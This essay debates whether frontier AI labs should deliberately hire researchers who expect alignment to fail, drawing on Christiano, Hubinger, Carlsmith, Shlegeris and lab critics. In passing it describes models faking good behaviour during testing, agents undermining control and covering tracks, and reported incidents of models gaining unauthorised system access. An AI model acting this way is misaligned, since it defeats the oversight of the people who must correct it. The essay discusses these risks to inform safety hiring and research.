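# Hiring alignment pessimists into frontier AI developers

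## What an alignment pessimist is, and what hiring one on purpose means

A company that builds advanced AI must decide how to treat applicants for safety research jobs who expect its central safety effort to fail. It can ignore that belief or count it against them. It can also deliberately recruit such people because it thinks a staff who all expect success will be slow to notice failure.

An alignment pessimist is someone who thinks that aligning very capable AI is so hard that present methods will probably fail. Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers and users intend, including when it is more capable than they are. Most of the difficulty lies in aligning systems more capable than people, because developers want their methods to keep working for superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at nearly everything. Frontier AI developers, or labs for short,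 are the companies that train the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

Paul Christiano, who comes close to that description, joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September 2026. He had led alignment at OpenAI before leaving in 2021. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, is not on track to reduce the risk of losing control to an acceptable level. The press called him a "doomer", as in Ammon News' *OpenAI adds a prominent AI doomer to its board of directors* (2026). Yet he put the risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, which many readers would not call doom. The label covers several different beliefs, and a lab that wanted to recruit pessimists would have to know which one it was looking for.

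### Why someone might expect present methods to fail

In much of today's alignment work, someone reads the record of what a model did and decides whether the behaviour was bad, and the developer adjusts the training. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, described most current models as "pretty well aligned" in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), an essay adapted from an internal company document. But he argued that their good behaviour is weak evidence of how their successors will behave. Adjusting the training this way requires a person who can tell a good result from a bad one. When a system's work becomes too complex for its overseers to follow, they have no reliable basis for correcting it.

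Hubinger worries more about what training rewards. Suppose a developer trains a model to run a business profitably over a long period. Gathering money and influence helps with that task, so the training favours a model that gathers them. Enough of this training may produce an agent with lasting goals of its own. Such an agent has a reason to behave well during testing, because bad behaviour would lead the developer to change those goals. Training that responds only to behaviour would then leave even bad goals unchanged. In early 2024 Hubinger gave this route a 20–25% chance of proving catastrophic. In late 2025 he still ranked it the most concerning of the three routes he had listed, though he said developers had not yet really encountered it because they did little training on long real-world tasks. Ten months later, Christiano was less reassuring on a related point. He wrote that training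 agents to get as much reward as they can might lead them to undermine human control and cover their tracks, and that recent public incidents suggest this is more than a theoretical possibility.

The labs plan to address these problems largely by having AI do the remaining research. Hubinger calls that "a very good plan" but thinks people will still face the hard problems, because the AI researcher itself needs aligning and there may be little time left when it is ready. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who left the funder Open Philanthropy for Anthropic in late 2025, is more critical. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he writes that the plan amounts to getting lucky or getting AIs to solve the problem for us. The second option means relying on systems that people have little experience with, whose output they increasingly struggle to evaluate, and which might be working against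 them. People would also be doing this under commercial and geopolitical pressure, in a field where researchers cannot learn from the worst failures by trial and error. Much of the disagreement between pessimists and optimists is about whether people could check the AI's research well enough, and soon enough, to rely on it.

### Three beliefs that "pessimist" runs together

People outside the field mostly hear about the risk estimate, a person's stated probability that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent catastrophe. Insiders call it p(doom), and Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) warns that some who quote a figure mean literal extinction while others include lesser disasters. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton has said 10–20%, Elon Musk as much as 20%, and Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei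 25% that things go "really, really badly". These figures don't all measure the same thing. One person's estimates can also vary. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) quotes Hinton suggesting 10% over twenty years and, on another occasion, more than 50%.

Someone can also give a high estimate of the chance of catastrophe without doubting alignment. Axios lists bad actors turning powerful AI into a weapon among the paths to catastrophe. Someone who mainly fears this could still think alignment will go well, because an AI that reliably does what its user intends would also be useful to a malicious user.

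The belief that present alignment methods will not scale is a different matter, and it can sit beside a modest risk estimate. In the same statement that gave the 4%, Christiano wrote that he expects people to lose control of superintelligence for good if they build it without "more robust alignment". There is no contradiction, because the chance of catastrophe by a given date depends on several things:

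P(catastrophe by the date) = P(superintelligence by then) × P(losing control of it, if it exists) × P(catastrophe, if control is lost)

This simplified version leaves out disasters that need no superintelligence. It still shows that a person can set the middle term near one and get a small product because they expect superintelligence to come later. Someone who expects better methods to arrive first would set the middle term lower, even if they thought the present methods would fail. In the interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2026 that there was perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slowed down. On that figure, even someone certain that alignment would fail could put the year's risk from superintelligence no higher than one in three. Christiano's own estimate of the year's risk was by then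 closer to 10% than to 1%, well above his September estimate. His remark that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence matters more to an employer, because it is a judgement about methods and could stay the same while his yearly estimate changed with the news.

Many people treat the third belief, that labs should stop, as following from the other two. Herd writes in *Seth Herd's Shortform* that if alignment is very hard "we must Shut It Down or likely die", though a reply on the same page disputes this. Carlsmith's position shows how the inference can fail. He gives a "double-digit" probability that the technology destroys humanity's future, says that no company has an adequate plan, and supports capability restraint, which for him means slowing or halting frontier development through worldwide coordination and enforcement. He does not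 conclude that Anthropic should shut down alone, since some competitors would carry on whatever it did, and still less that people worried about safety should not work there. So "labs should stop" can mean that all of them should stop together, that this one should stop now, or that decent people should leave. A lab can readily employ someone who believes the first, but someone who believes the last will not apply.

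A person can also want a halt for reasons that have little to do with whether alignment works. Christiano argues that labs should pause their work on better algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft ("I think they should stop that right now," quoted in Constantin (2026), *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). Part of his reasoning is that a lab that stopped to deal with a dangerous model would gain little if a rival had already stolen it.

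The belief about methods matters most of the three for hiring. If Amodei already puts the risk at 25%, recruiting people for their high risk estimates may not bring in anyone who disagrees with management. Recruiting people who want an immediate halt would leave very few candidates. Someone who expects the present methods to fail disagrees with the lab about its technical work, and can say which test result would be misleading or which safeguard would fail.

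### From "more than 10 percent" to near-certainty

Lab staff such as Hubinger are at the milder end. In September 2026 he put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at "more than 10%", as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. That does not clearly make him a pessimist about alignment. His 2025 essay uses his colleague Chris Olah's scale of difficulty, which runs from trivial through the steam engine and the Apollo programme to P vs. NP, a famously hard problem in theoretical computer science. Hubinger thinks alignment is quite possibly as hard as Apollo and is somewhat sceptical that it is harder. Because Apollo succeeded, though at enormous cost, a person can hold that view and regard the present effort as far too small without expecting it to fail.

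Carlsmith is a little closer to pessimism. He describes himself as substantially more worried about misalignment than the median view at Anthropic, among both leaders and staff, and says that working through the best plan he could find made him gloomier. But he too says that the plan leaves far more risk than a prudent civilisation would accept, which is a weaker claim than that it will probably fail. A surgeon might refuse to perform an operation that kills one patient in five, yet still expect the next patient to live. Much of the worry that lab employees voice in public is of this kind and falls short of alignment pessimism by the strict definition.

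Christiano comes closer to meeting the definition, at least when each current method is considered on its own. Herd places him and Rohin Shah, a long-time safety researcher, in a middle group that is more worried than optimists who came to the subject recently, but much less worried than the leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI is a nonprofit that has studied the problem for two decades, and its leaders put the chance of doom above 90%.

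Those leaders are Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that a superintelligence built with "anything remotely like current techniques" would kill everyone on Earth. Bensinger and colleagues, including Yudkowsky and Soares, set out the reasoning for MIRI in four steps: AI progress will not stop at the human level, a superintelligence will very probably pursue goals, those goals will very probably be the wrong ones, and a superintelligence with the wrong goals would be lethal. MIRI is confident of the third step, which is the claim about alignment, while Hubinger is uncertain about it.

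Even this position is conditional. Soares told The Times that the chance of extinction is "at least 95%" if current trends continue, as reported in *AI poses 95% risk of human extinction, expert says* (2025). The condition matters because the book calls for an immediate halt to the development of superintelligence, and Yudkowsky and Soares think the situation "is not hopeless", according to Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Ethics*, a university summary. They hold all three beliefs at once, which helps explain why outsiders treat them as a single belief. A LessWrong *Book Review* accepts the thesis but adds "probably" before "dies".

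A p(doom) percentage is a poor guide to where someone stands on this range. Simon Fraser University's *Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position* sorts public figures by their reasoning, from those who think external control of AI is enough to those who think alignment is unsolvable. It also cautions against comparing the numbers directly. A lab that wanted pessimists would do better to ask applicants which of its methods they expect to fail, and when, than to ask for a number.

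### Hiring on purpose, and what it is not

A lab hires a pessimist on purpose when it counts the applicant's expectation that the safety plan will fail as a reason to make the offer. Such a lab would lean towards a candidate who expects the plan to fail over an equally able one who expects it to work, at least while few of its staff were pessimists.

Ordinary safety hiring selects for skill, and any pessimism that comes with it is incidental. When OpenAI had about 400 employees and roughly seven people on its scalable alignment team, *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* blamed the small number on a shortage of excellent researchers, and said that OpenAI would have loved to hire more. A lab could hire all the excellent researchers it needed and still end up with a safety team that agreed on everything important. Judging by his account, Carlsmith's move to Anthropic also looks like ordinary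 hiring, since he went to help design the character of Claude, the company's AI model, and thought his background especially suited him to that work.

Appointing a devil's advocate costs less than hiring a pessimist. The lab tells someone already on the staff to argue against the majority, whatever that person believes. A genuine dissenter thinks the majority is wrong and will probably still think so after the meeting, whereas a devil's advocate can drop the objection in good conscience when the exercise ends. Psychologists have compared the two in experiments.

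A lab can also pay outside evaluators to test its models. They may be as pessimistic as any employee, and their careers do not depend on the lab. But they see only what their contract allows, often when the model is nearly finished, and they have no part in the daily choices about what to train and how. An employee may have some part in those choices. Decision weight, a person's share of influence over a given decision, is what counts, and a pessimist on staff can have almost none.

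Christiano's appointment fits none of these neatly. He is a board member, not an employee, and his stated hope of providing "expertise and assistance" doesn't show that OpenAI chose him for his doubts. He may still have more influence over decisions than most staff. Dmytro Sizov (2026) reported for the Ukrainian site InternetUA that Christiano's committee has the final say on whether OpenAI releases new models.

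### The three positions

Advocates of deliberately hiring pessimists argue that labs attract and keep people who believe in the safety plan, and should correct for this by recruiting people who don't. Some pessimists disagree, arguing that anyone who expects disaster should stay out because labs mainly speed up progress towards it. *Several promising software engineers have asked me* says the answer to engineers who ask whether to work at a lab is always "No". Employers can object that companies should hire for ability, and that people who expect the work to fail may do it badly or obstruct it.

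These camps disagree about facts as well as values. If the labs already employ plenty of pessimists, the advocates are trying to solve a problem that doesn't exist, but checking this requires some way to measure beliefs that staff may have reasons to keep quiet. The employers' case is weaker if genuine dissenters improve a group's decisions rather than only slowing them down. The advocates' case is weaker if labs tend to push critics out, or keep them and carry on as before. Another question is whether pessimists change after they join. Before he started at Anthropic, Carlsmith listed among his worries that its culture might change his views and that its equity might make him less willing to act against its commercial interests. If that happens to most people who join, a lab could recruit pessimists for years and still have very few of them.

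## The case for recruiting pessimists

Nobody yet knows how hard it will be to align systems more capable than people, so a lab has to prepare for several possibilities, including bad ones. Advocates of recruiting pessimists think a staff who all expect success will neglect the bad possibilities, even if their employer sincerely promises to prepare for them.

### Preparing for the hard case

The premise comes from a lab, Anthropic, whose *Core views on AI safety* (March 2023) divided the possibilities into three scenarios. In the optimistic scenario, the techniques of the time are already largely sufficient for alignment, and the main dangers are misuse and social disruption. Those techniques included reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and the developer trains the model towards the ones they prefer. In the intermediate scenario, catastrophe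 is plausible, but a large scientific and engineering effort can prevent it. In the pessimistic scenario, nobody can control a system broadly more capable than people or give it the intended values, so nobody should build one.

Anthropic expected its role to depend on how hard alignment turned out to be. If alignment was easy, its safety work would mostly help the benefits of AI arrive sooner. In the intermediate scenario, it would look for safe ways to train powerful systems and spread them. In the pessimistic scenario, it would gather evidence that safety techniques cannot prevent disaster and "sound the alarm", so that the world's institutions could stop anyone from building dangerous AI. For cases just short of that, it suggested halting AI progress while researchers worked on safety.

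It is hard to know which scenario is the real one. Anthropic warned that the most pessimistic scenarios might look like the optimistic ones until very powerful systems exist, and concluded that it should always act as though it might be in a pessimistic scenario unless it had sufficient evidence otherwise. A model that passes very hard tests of its behaviour might be well aligned or might be pretending to be. Anthropic thought it nearly impossible to tell which without interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, and very difficult even with it.

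Anthropic backed a range of research programmes, but that approach does not commit a company to hiring anyone for their beliefs. Advocates of recruiting pessimists want a range of views among researchers as well, because researchers choose the experiments, decide how much harder to make a test that a model has just passed, and judge when a result is good enough. A researcher who expects the current methods to work has less reason to spend a year looking for a case in which they fail.

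Anthropic has divided alignment research into developing new ways to train well-behaved models and testing whether those methods work. It compared the two to the defending blue team and the attacking red team in a security exercise, and expected to depend more on the red team if alignment turned out to be harder. A pessimist is a natural recruit for the red team, though an optimist who enjoys finding flaws might do the job just as well.

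Hubinger's essay *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* gives reasons to start the red team's work early. The misaligned behaviour developers have found so far has been easy to spot, partly because the models write out their bad reasoning where researchers can read it. Hubinger expects later models to hide it better. He wants researchers to build misaligned models deliberately, to practise on problems close to the hard ones and show outsiders that those problems are real. He also points out that lab staff who have not worked on the hard problems themselves will be unable to judge whether an AI given those problems is making progress. This work requires people who take the hard case seriously, but they need not expect alignment to fail.

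Anthropic's public position has changed since 2023. In August 2026, its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) attributed recent incidents in which the company's models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems partly to two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. The next month, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) said that developers must slow the rate at which they make models more capable, so that work on preventing risks can keep up. Amodei's reasons were that AI had begun to speed up AI research and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack.

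*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei announced on 30 November that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve its security and alignment. A commenter on the post said Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety. Moving them puts more people on the problem but doesn't necessarily add anyone who doubts the approach.

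Despite this worry, Amodei seems to believe in something like the intermediate scenario. He wrote that an extra year or two spent on alignment could "greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong". *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026), by his critic Nate Soares, quotes him as saying in a September interview that the "chance that things go wrong" is "not all that high". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calls Amodei's outlook the "operational excellence" theory of alignment in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026). In an earlier post, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), Mowshowitz judged that the company is well placed if the problem is difficult but within reach of its approaches, and that things look "rather grim for everyone" if it is much harder than that.

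Advocates can reasonably say that managers with this outlook need someone to keep checking it against the worse scenario. Amodei's partial answer is that Anthropic has committed to giving outside evaluators, from groups such as the nonprofit METR, ongoing access like an employee's so that they can help assess its training processes as well as its finished models. They could catch some of what a pessimist on staff would, but, like other outside evaluators, they would not choose which alignment methods the company develops.

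### Ten people at a careless company

Anthropic at least says it wants to know if its methods are failing. In *Ten people on the inside*, Buck Shlegeris (2025), an AI safety researcher at Redwood Research, imagines a much less promising employer. This developer is in a great hurry, incompetent at safety measures and unwilling to put much effort into them. It says it cares about AI risk but does not take seriously the possibility that its own systems might work against it, although ten of its employees do.

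For comparison, he describes a cautious developer that wants less than a 1% chance that its AIs escape in their first year of use, and less than 5% even if they try hard to defeat the safeguards. He doubts that competition will let companies meet that standard, and he thinks safety researchers spend too much of their time planning for responsible developers with a comfortable lead.

The ten have very little political capital. In Shlegeris's picture, they keep their jobs by making it easier for the company to let them carry on than to fire them. So their measures must use few resources, and he sometimes imagines them with 3% of the company's computing power. The measures must also make almost no work for anyone else, because colleagues will undo whatever slows them down. Within those limits, the ten could collect concrete evidence of danger, install safeguards that make it harder for an AI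 to escape, and do alignment research aimed at producing a model they would be comfortable deferring to. Far more worried people would be working outside the company than inside it, and those outsiders could develop techniques for the ten to adopt.

Shlegeris concludes that "ten is much better than zero," provided that the ten are really thoughtful about it. He usually advises people not to leave a company with very few safety staff, though he says it depends on their skills. He makes an exception for Anthropic, where one more person adds much less because many people will already try to implement reasonable safety techniques. He thinks it may still be a good place to do research that other companies can use.

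This complicates the case for recruiting pessimists on purpose. A company careful enough to want them may gain the least from hiring another, while a careless company, where the first few would matter most, is unlikely to recruit any. One partial answer is that Shlegeris is counting people who would implement safety techniques, and a company can have hundreds of them but few who doubt that the techniques will work. His argument does not address how many of Anthropic's staff have such doubts.

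Several readers thought he was too hopeful about the ten. Zac wrote that he "far overestimates the influence and resources" they would have. Rohin Shah, drawing on his experience at Google, objected that there are "approximately zero useful things" a safety team can do without making somebody's work harder, since even finding out what another team is doing means bothering that team. Shah later conceded that the ten might be able to monitor the company's internal use of its AI after the fact, which would disrupt relatively few people.

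Shah also disputed the 3%. Ten people among roughly a thousand researchers make up 1% of the headcount, and he expected them to get less than their share of the computing power, perhaps 0.3%, because the company would value their work less than other researchers'. A commenter who had persuaded Shlegeris to raise the figure replied that some of what the ten wanted, such as monitoring or using models for safety research, would be easy to justify on other grounds. The disagreement matters little, because Shah thought useful safety work was possible even with 0.3%.

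The dispute over who the ten are matters more for hiring. Shah doubted that ten safety researchers picked at random would accomplish much. A defender of the scenario agreed that at least some of them would need "serious hustle and political savvy", and said this is atypical among AI safety people. Another reader warned that the company might isolate the ten from other teams, or decide that people worried about misalignment cause constant trouble and stop hiring them. If these readers are right, a lab that selected for pessimism alone could hire people who see a danger clearly but don't know how to get anyone to act on it.

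### Carlsmith's reasons for joining

In November 2025, Carlsmith explained why he was joining Anthropic despite his double-digit risk estimate and his view that no lab had an adequate plan. He thought working there might be the best way he could help, though he was not certain.

Part of Carlsmith's case is that an AI lab can do things others cannot. It can study the most capable models and publish the results, show the public and governments when those models behave alarmingly, and argue for regulation or a pause with the credibility of a company that builds the technology. He thinks Anthropic is unusually likely to do these things, and that their value outweighs its share in speeding up the race. But he is "less sure than I'd like to be", and he is wary of any story in which Anthropic does the right thing at crippling cost to its business. He feels worse about the industry when he imagines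 it without Anthropic, though he notes that a fair comparison must also include what its staff would be doing instead.

His case does not depend entirely on the company being good for the world. He says that, as a first guess, an employee adds to whatever the employer is already doing, which is bad if the employer does harm, but one person's work can still have the opposite effect. He knows people doing safety work at institutions he considers much more likely than Anthropic to be harmful on balance, and he thinks they are right to be there.

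Carlsmith also argues that someone who wants capability restraint can work for it from inside a lab. A lab can help by setting standards for judging danger, sharing credible evidence of danger and supporting regulation. Restraint also gives researchers time, which they must use to learn how to make AI safe. He later argued for restraint in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, an essay he wrote while working at Anthropic, though he spoke only for himself. Before he joined, he and the company agreed that he would need its approval only for public writing about his work there.

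He took a job helping to write the instructions for how Claude should behave, but he admits that most of the misalignment risk may come from AIs that disobey their instructions, which better instructions would do little to prevent. He argues that even an obedient model could do catastrophic harm if its instructions were badly chosen, and that the line between obeying and disobeying is often unclear. He also wanted to see firsthand what it would take to carry out the alignment plans he had been writing about.

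Anthropic already employs a large share of the people who worry about AI safety, which risks groupthink and leaves other places short of talent. Carlsmith makes no real attempt to defend making this worse, and says he is mostly "biting the bullet" on it. He had planned some safeguards against changing his views to fit in.

One reader thought the post read "as a full justification for not working at Anthropic" and accused Carlsmith of straining to justify taking the job. Another replied that he simply weighs the objections differently. Both readings are possible, since he lists the objections at length and answers several of them with judgements that outsiders can't check. His reasons would help a recruiter persuade other doubters to join, because they show why a very worried person might accept an offer. But he wrote the post before he started, so it isn't evidence of what such a person achieves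 at a lab or how much a lab should want to hire one.

### What a hired pessimist is worth

A rough model can make that explicit. Suppose that a lab hires one pessimist to review important decisions, such as whether to release a model or whether to rely on a particular safety test. The value of the hire is then

V = n(p·q·L − f·C) − K

where

- n is the number of decisions the pessimist reviews
- p is the chance that a decision contains a grave error that only the pessimist sees
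- q is the chance that the pessimist's objection changes the decision
- L is the loss avoided when it does
- f is the rate of false alarms per decision, and C is the cost of each one
- K is the fixed cost of employing the person, whatever they find.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that n = 50, p = 0.02 and f = 0.1, and that L = 100, C = 1 and K = 10 in any common unit of value. Over fifty decisions the lab can expect one grave error that only the pessimist catches and five false alarms. The false alarms lose 5 and the fixed cost is 10, so the hire has to save at least 15 to be worth making. With these figures the formula reduces to V = 100q − 15.

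| Chance that an objection changes the decision (q) | Expected loss avoided | False alarms and fixed cost | Value of the hire (V) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 20 | 15 | 5 |
| 0.15 | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 5 | 15 | −10 |

The pessimist is equally perceptive in every row, and the rows differ only in how likely anyone is to act on the objection. Because p and q are multiplied, influence matters as much as being right. A pessimist whom colleagues heed one time in twenty would need to spot three times as many grave errors to break even. Recruiters will tend to look for p, by asking candidates what they think is wrong with the lab's methods, but q depends largely on what the lab does after the hire.

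A lab can try to raise q by giving doubters a formal role. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rated the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions by the company's deployed models as very low but not fully negligible. Anthropic published two reviews alongside it; METR wrote one and Hubinger co-wrote the other. Colleagues will find it harder to ignore an objection in a published review than one raised over lunch, though they may still not change a decision because of it. How often internal critics have changed decisions is an empirical question.

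The definition of p also explains Shlegeris's view of Anthropic. Because p counts only errors that nobody else would catch, it shrinks as a company hires more people with the same worries. A second pessimist who doubts the same method for the same reasons may add very little, but one with a different objection could add a good deal.

The value of the hire also depends heavily on L. If L is 1,000 instead of 100, the hire is worth 35 even when q is only 0.05, and someone who thinks human extinction is at stake will set L far higher. On that reasoning, almost any chance of being heard would justify the hire. But L counts only the loss that the changed decision avoids, which may be small if a rival makes the same mistake a month later. The lab would also bear only part of the loss from a catastrophe, while it bears all of K and most of the cost of false alarms, so it could turn down a pessimist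 whom the rest of the world would want it to employ.

The formula treats q as fixed, but each false alarm makes colleagues less inclined to listen to the next warning, so a high f does more damage than the formula implies. It also treats a pessimist purely as a reviewer and leaves out research, such as work on the deliberately misaligned models that Hubinger wants, which might be worth more than all of the person's objections. It omits possible downsides of hiring as well, since the person might help make the company's models more capable, and employing a well-known critic might improve the company's reputation.

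Finally, it omits what the same person could have done elsewhere. That loss falls mostly on the world rather than the lab, so the lab has little reason to consider it. Carlsmith did consider it, and wrote that if he ever left Anthropic, the most likely reason would be that he could do better work elsewhere.

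## The case that pessimists should stay outside

In October 2026 Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, published an open letter to the researchers he had trained. In *Bengio: ‘If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies’* (2026), he recalled playing down his colleagues' warnings for years so that he could keep doing work he loved. Someone who follows the headline's advice would refuse a lab's offer even if the lab wanted to hire them because of their doubts.

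Two earlier writers set out the reasoning in more detail. The writer whose answer to software engineers is always "No" posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site where people discuss how to do the most good. This writer argues that a lab's main product is research that makes AI more capable, that no lab is on track to solve the hard problems of alignment, and that helping with such research therefore hastens human extinction. Remmelt Ellen argues in *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* that even safety researchers do harm at DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic, because they cannot catch up with engineers who keep making the systems more complex and connecting them to more of the world.

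### An employee strengthens the employer

The basic argument, which Carlsmith grants as a first guess, is that an employee helps the employer do more of whatever it is already doing. He calls this the most central reason, judging by consequences, not to work for a harmful institution. A good recruit solves problems, helps colleagues and attracts other good recruits, whatever they privately believe about the company's plans.

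Shaya Zarkesh, who led a research infrastructure team at Anthropic and left in about August 2026, came to doubt that the company does more good than harm. *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026) credits Anthropic with valuable alignment research and real sacrifices, such as delaying its next model. But it argues that Anthropic sped up the race by advancing the frontier itself, pressuring OpenAI and Google, and helping Chinese developers, who could train their models on the outputs of Anthropic's. Zarkesh thinks good intentions contributed to this, because staff who believe their company is the most responsible one have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, which makes compromises on safety easier to justify.

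The usual reply is that refusing the job changes little. Halberstadt (2026), in *Stop boycotting alignment roles!*, says that labs have no shortage of talented applicants, and that someone just as good will take the job without caring about extinction. A rough formula shows what this reply needs:

Value of taking the job = (a − a′)M + (d − d′) − o

Here M is the good that comes of making the company a little stronger, and it is negative if the company does harm. The recruit would strengthen the company by a, and the next candidate would strengthen it by a′. The recruit would also do an amount of good d by pushing against the company's general direction, for instance by getting it to delay an unsafe release, and the next candidate would do d′. The good the recruit could do outside is o.

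If the two candidates are equally useful to the company, a − a′ is zero and M drops out. The harm the company does is then no reason to refuse, because the company would do as much harm with the other candidate. The decision depends on whether the recruit would push back enough more than the other candidate to make up for the work they give up outside.

The Forum writer notes that this reply awkwardly assumes the recruit is better than anyone else at making AI safe but no better at building it. For a pessimist this is less odd than it sounds, since two equally skilled engineers can hold very different beliefs. But the reply also assumes that the next candidate is less worried. If a lab selects for pessimism, its second choice may also be a pessimist, and then refusing the job does little harm.

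Ellen objects to considering candidates one at a time. Protests work better when many people turn up, and if a whole community refused lab jobs and said why, the public would learn more than it could from any single refusal. Ellen would "rather see less talented sketchy-looking people join the AGI labs". This answers the point about replacement, but only if enough people join the boycott. A pessimist who refuses alone gives up influence inside the lab and does not bring about a boycott.

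People also disagree about how much an employee can push back. A commenter on Ellen's post argued that beliefs within an organisation converge over time, so a few persuasive people who say "this will kill us all if we're not really careful" can shift what everyone believes. The commenter preferred ordinary engineering jobs to safety jobs, because colleagues can easily dismiss a safety specialist's worries as part of the role. The Forum writer thinks nobody joining now could slow a lab from within, because a new employee would have to gain influence, keep their own views, push the company against its financial interests and survive the backlash.

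### Safety research that helps the product

Even a recruit who does only safety research may speed the company up. The Forum writer's best example is RLHF, which began as alignment research and did much to make chatbots marketable. Interpretability research might also reveal ways to make models more efficient, and a lab can train its models to do better on tests designed to detect dangerous abilities. Ellen adds that hearing about a newly discovered danger may inspire colleagues to build the capability behind it.

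Economics gives some support to this worry. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) points out that spending on safety is hard to separate from spending on product quality, so competition should lead companies to invest considerably in preventing many kinds of accident anyway. But the paper argues that frontier companies neglect forward-looking research on rare catastrophes. If so, a pessimist who works on ordinary product failures at a lab adds to work the lab already has good reason to fund.

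*Safetywashing* (2024) warns that scores on some safety benchmarks rise with a model's general capability, so a company can present a more capable model as progress on safety. It recommends testing for safety properties that don't improve simply because a model gets bigger. A pessimist could apply the same standard when choosing a job, by asking whether the work would still be worth doing if it didn't improve the product.

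People also disagree about whether faster release is bad. Critics of alignment work on today's models say that a company can't release a model until it behaves well, so better alignment brings the release forward. They add that this work may prevent a "warning shot", a smaller disaster that would frighten governments into stopping the race. Defenders reply that such work could let people safely use AI a generation or two more advanced than they otherwise could, and then use it to speed up alignment research. Halberstadt, who describes both sides, thinks the dispute matters to independent researchers choosing a topic but not to people considering a lab job, since the lab will fill the post anyway. On this view, the post is better filled by someone who prefers research that might still work on superintelligence to "papering over the cracks in existing models".

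That depends on the lab letting the recruit choose. Ellen warns that managers can order staff to do work they never signed up for, and that employees who refuse may lose their jobs.

### Borrowed credibility

Safety-washing means using safety staff or safety research to make a company look more careful than it is. According to Ellen, it helps labs recruit idealistic researchers, lobby politicians and sell to consumers. Even sound research can mislead the public if people take it as a sign that the whole company is careful. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, accused it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives, but Stanciuc reports that he called their safety work inadequate to the pressure it operates under, not fake.

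Deliberately hiring a pessimist is especially useful for safety-washing, because when a well-known critic joins a lab, outsiders may conclude that even the critic now trusts the company. One commenter on Ellen's post argued that the safety-washing would go on without the recruit, only "marginally less effectively". That is plausible for an unknown engineer, but a lab cannot easily replace a well-known critic. In that case, a − a′ in the formula is well above zero, and the harm the company does becomes a reason to refuse the job after all.

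People who recommend lab jobs may lend the labs credibility too. Ellen objected that the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours listed lab jobs, including some that had little to do with safety, as "handpicked" ways to tackle the world's most pressing problems. Its staff answered that a lab job, even one outside safety, can be the best career step for some readers, and that they expected people to disagree about how to weigh the considerations.

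A recruit can reduce the problem by being open about what taking the job does and doesn't mean. Carlsmith wrote about joining Anthropic partly for that reason. He admitted that his choice was in some part a real endorsement, since he would feel less comfortable at some of the company's competitors, but he also said that Anthropic has a serious chance of playing an important part in human extinction. Still, more people will hear that he took the job than will read several thousand words of qualifications.

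Bagiński and Buteau argue that people who join labs to reduce the risk, but would prefer a ban on building this kind of AI, should say so publicly. They accept softer wording from those who need to protect their standing at work. A commenter on *Safety researchers should take a public stance* objected that a ban may not be the best plan, even if it is attractive in theory.

Some insiders already speak this way. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that when Coxon resigned, some of his prominent colleagues who had stayed at Anthropic publicly agreed that the race could end in disaster. Statements like these make it harder to treat a job at the company as a vote of confidence. They might also reassure people, because a company that lets its staff say such things looks honest. Public warnings protect against safety-washing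 only if people remember the warnings better than they remember that the company allowed them.

### Who would do the work outside

Every pessimist who joins a lab is one fewer available to the organisations that check the labs. Universities have already lost much of their role in the field. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that industry produced 90% of notable AI models by 2024. It also argues that safety research inside companies will always struggle to compete with projects that more obviously make money.

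A careful lab that deliberately recruited pessimists could also end up taking them from the labs that most need them. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) describes a consistent pattern in which safety researchers who leave frontier labs go to Anthropic or to new ventures, where their discoveries have little direct effect on OpenAI's models.

The standard answer is that outside research is wasted if nobody inside a lab can apply it. The Forum writer replies that ordinary engineers could follow a "Manual of Flawless Alignment" if outsiders wrote one. Perhaps they could, but no such manual exists. Engineers will more likely have to work with incomplete and disputed results, and a lab would want people who understand the hard problems to decide which ones to trust.

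At an evaluator such as METR, a pessimist can test and criticise several companies, and a lab cannot dismiss them or move them to another project. Joe Benton made that move from Anthropic's safety team. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), he argues that competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety, which is a reason to watch all of them. However, the labs still control much of what an evaluator sees.

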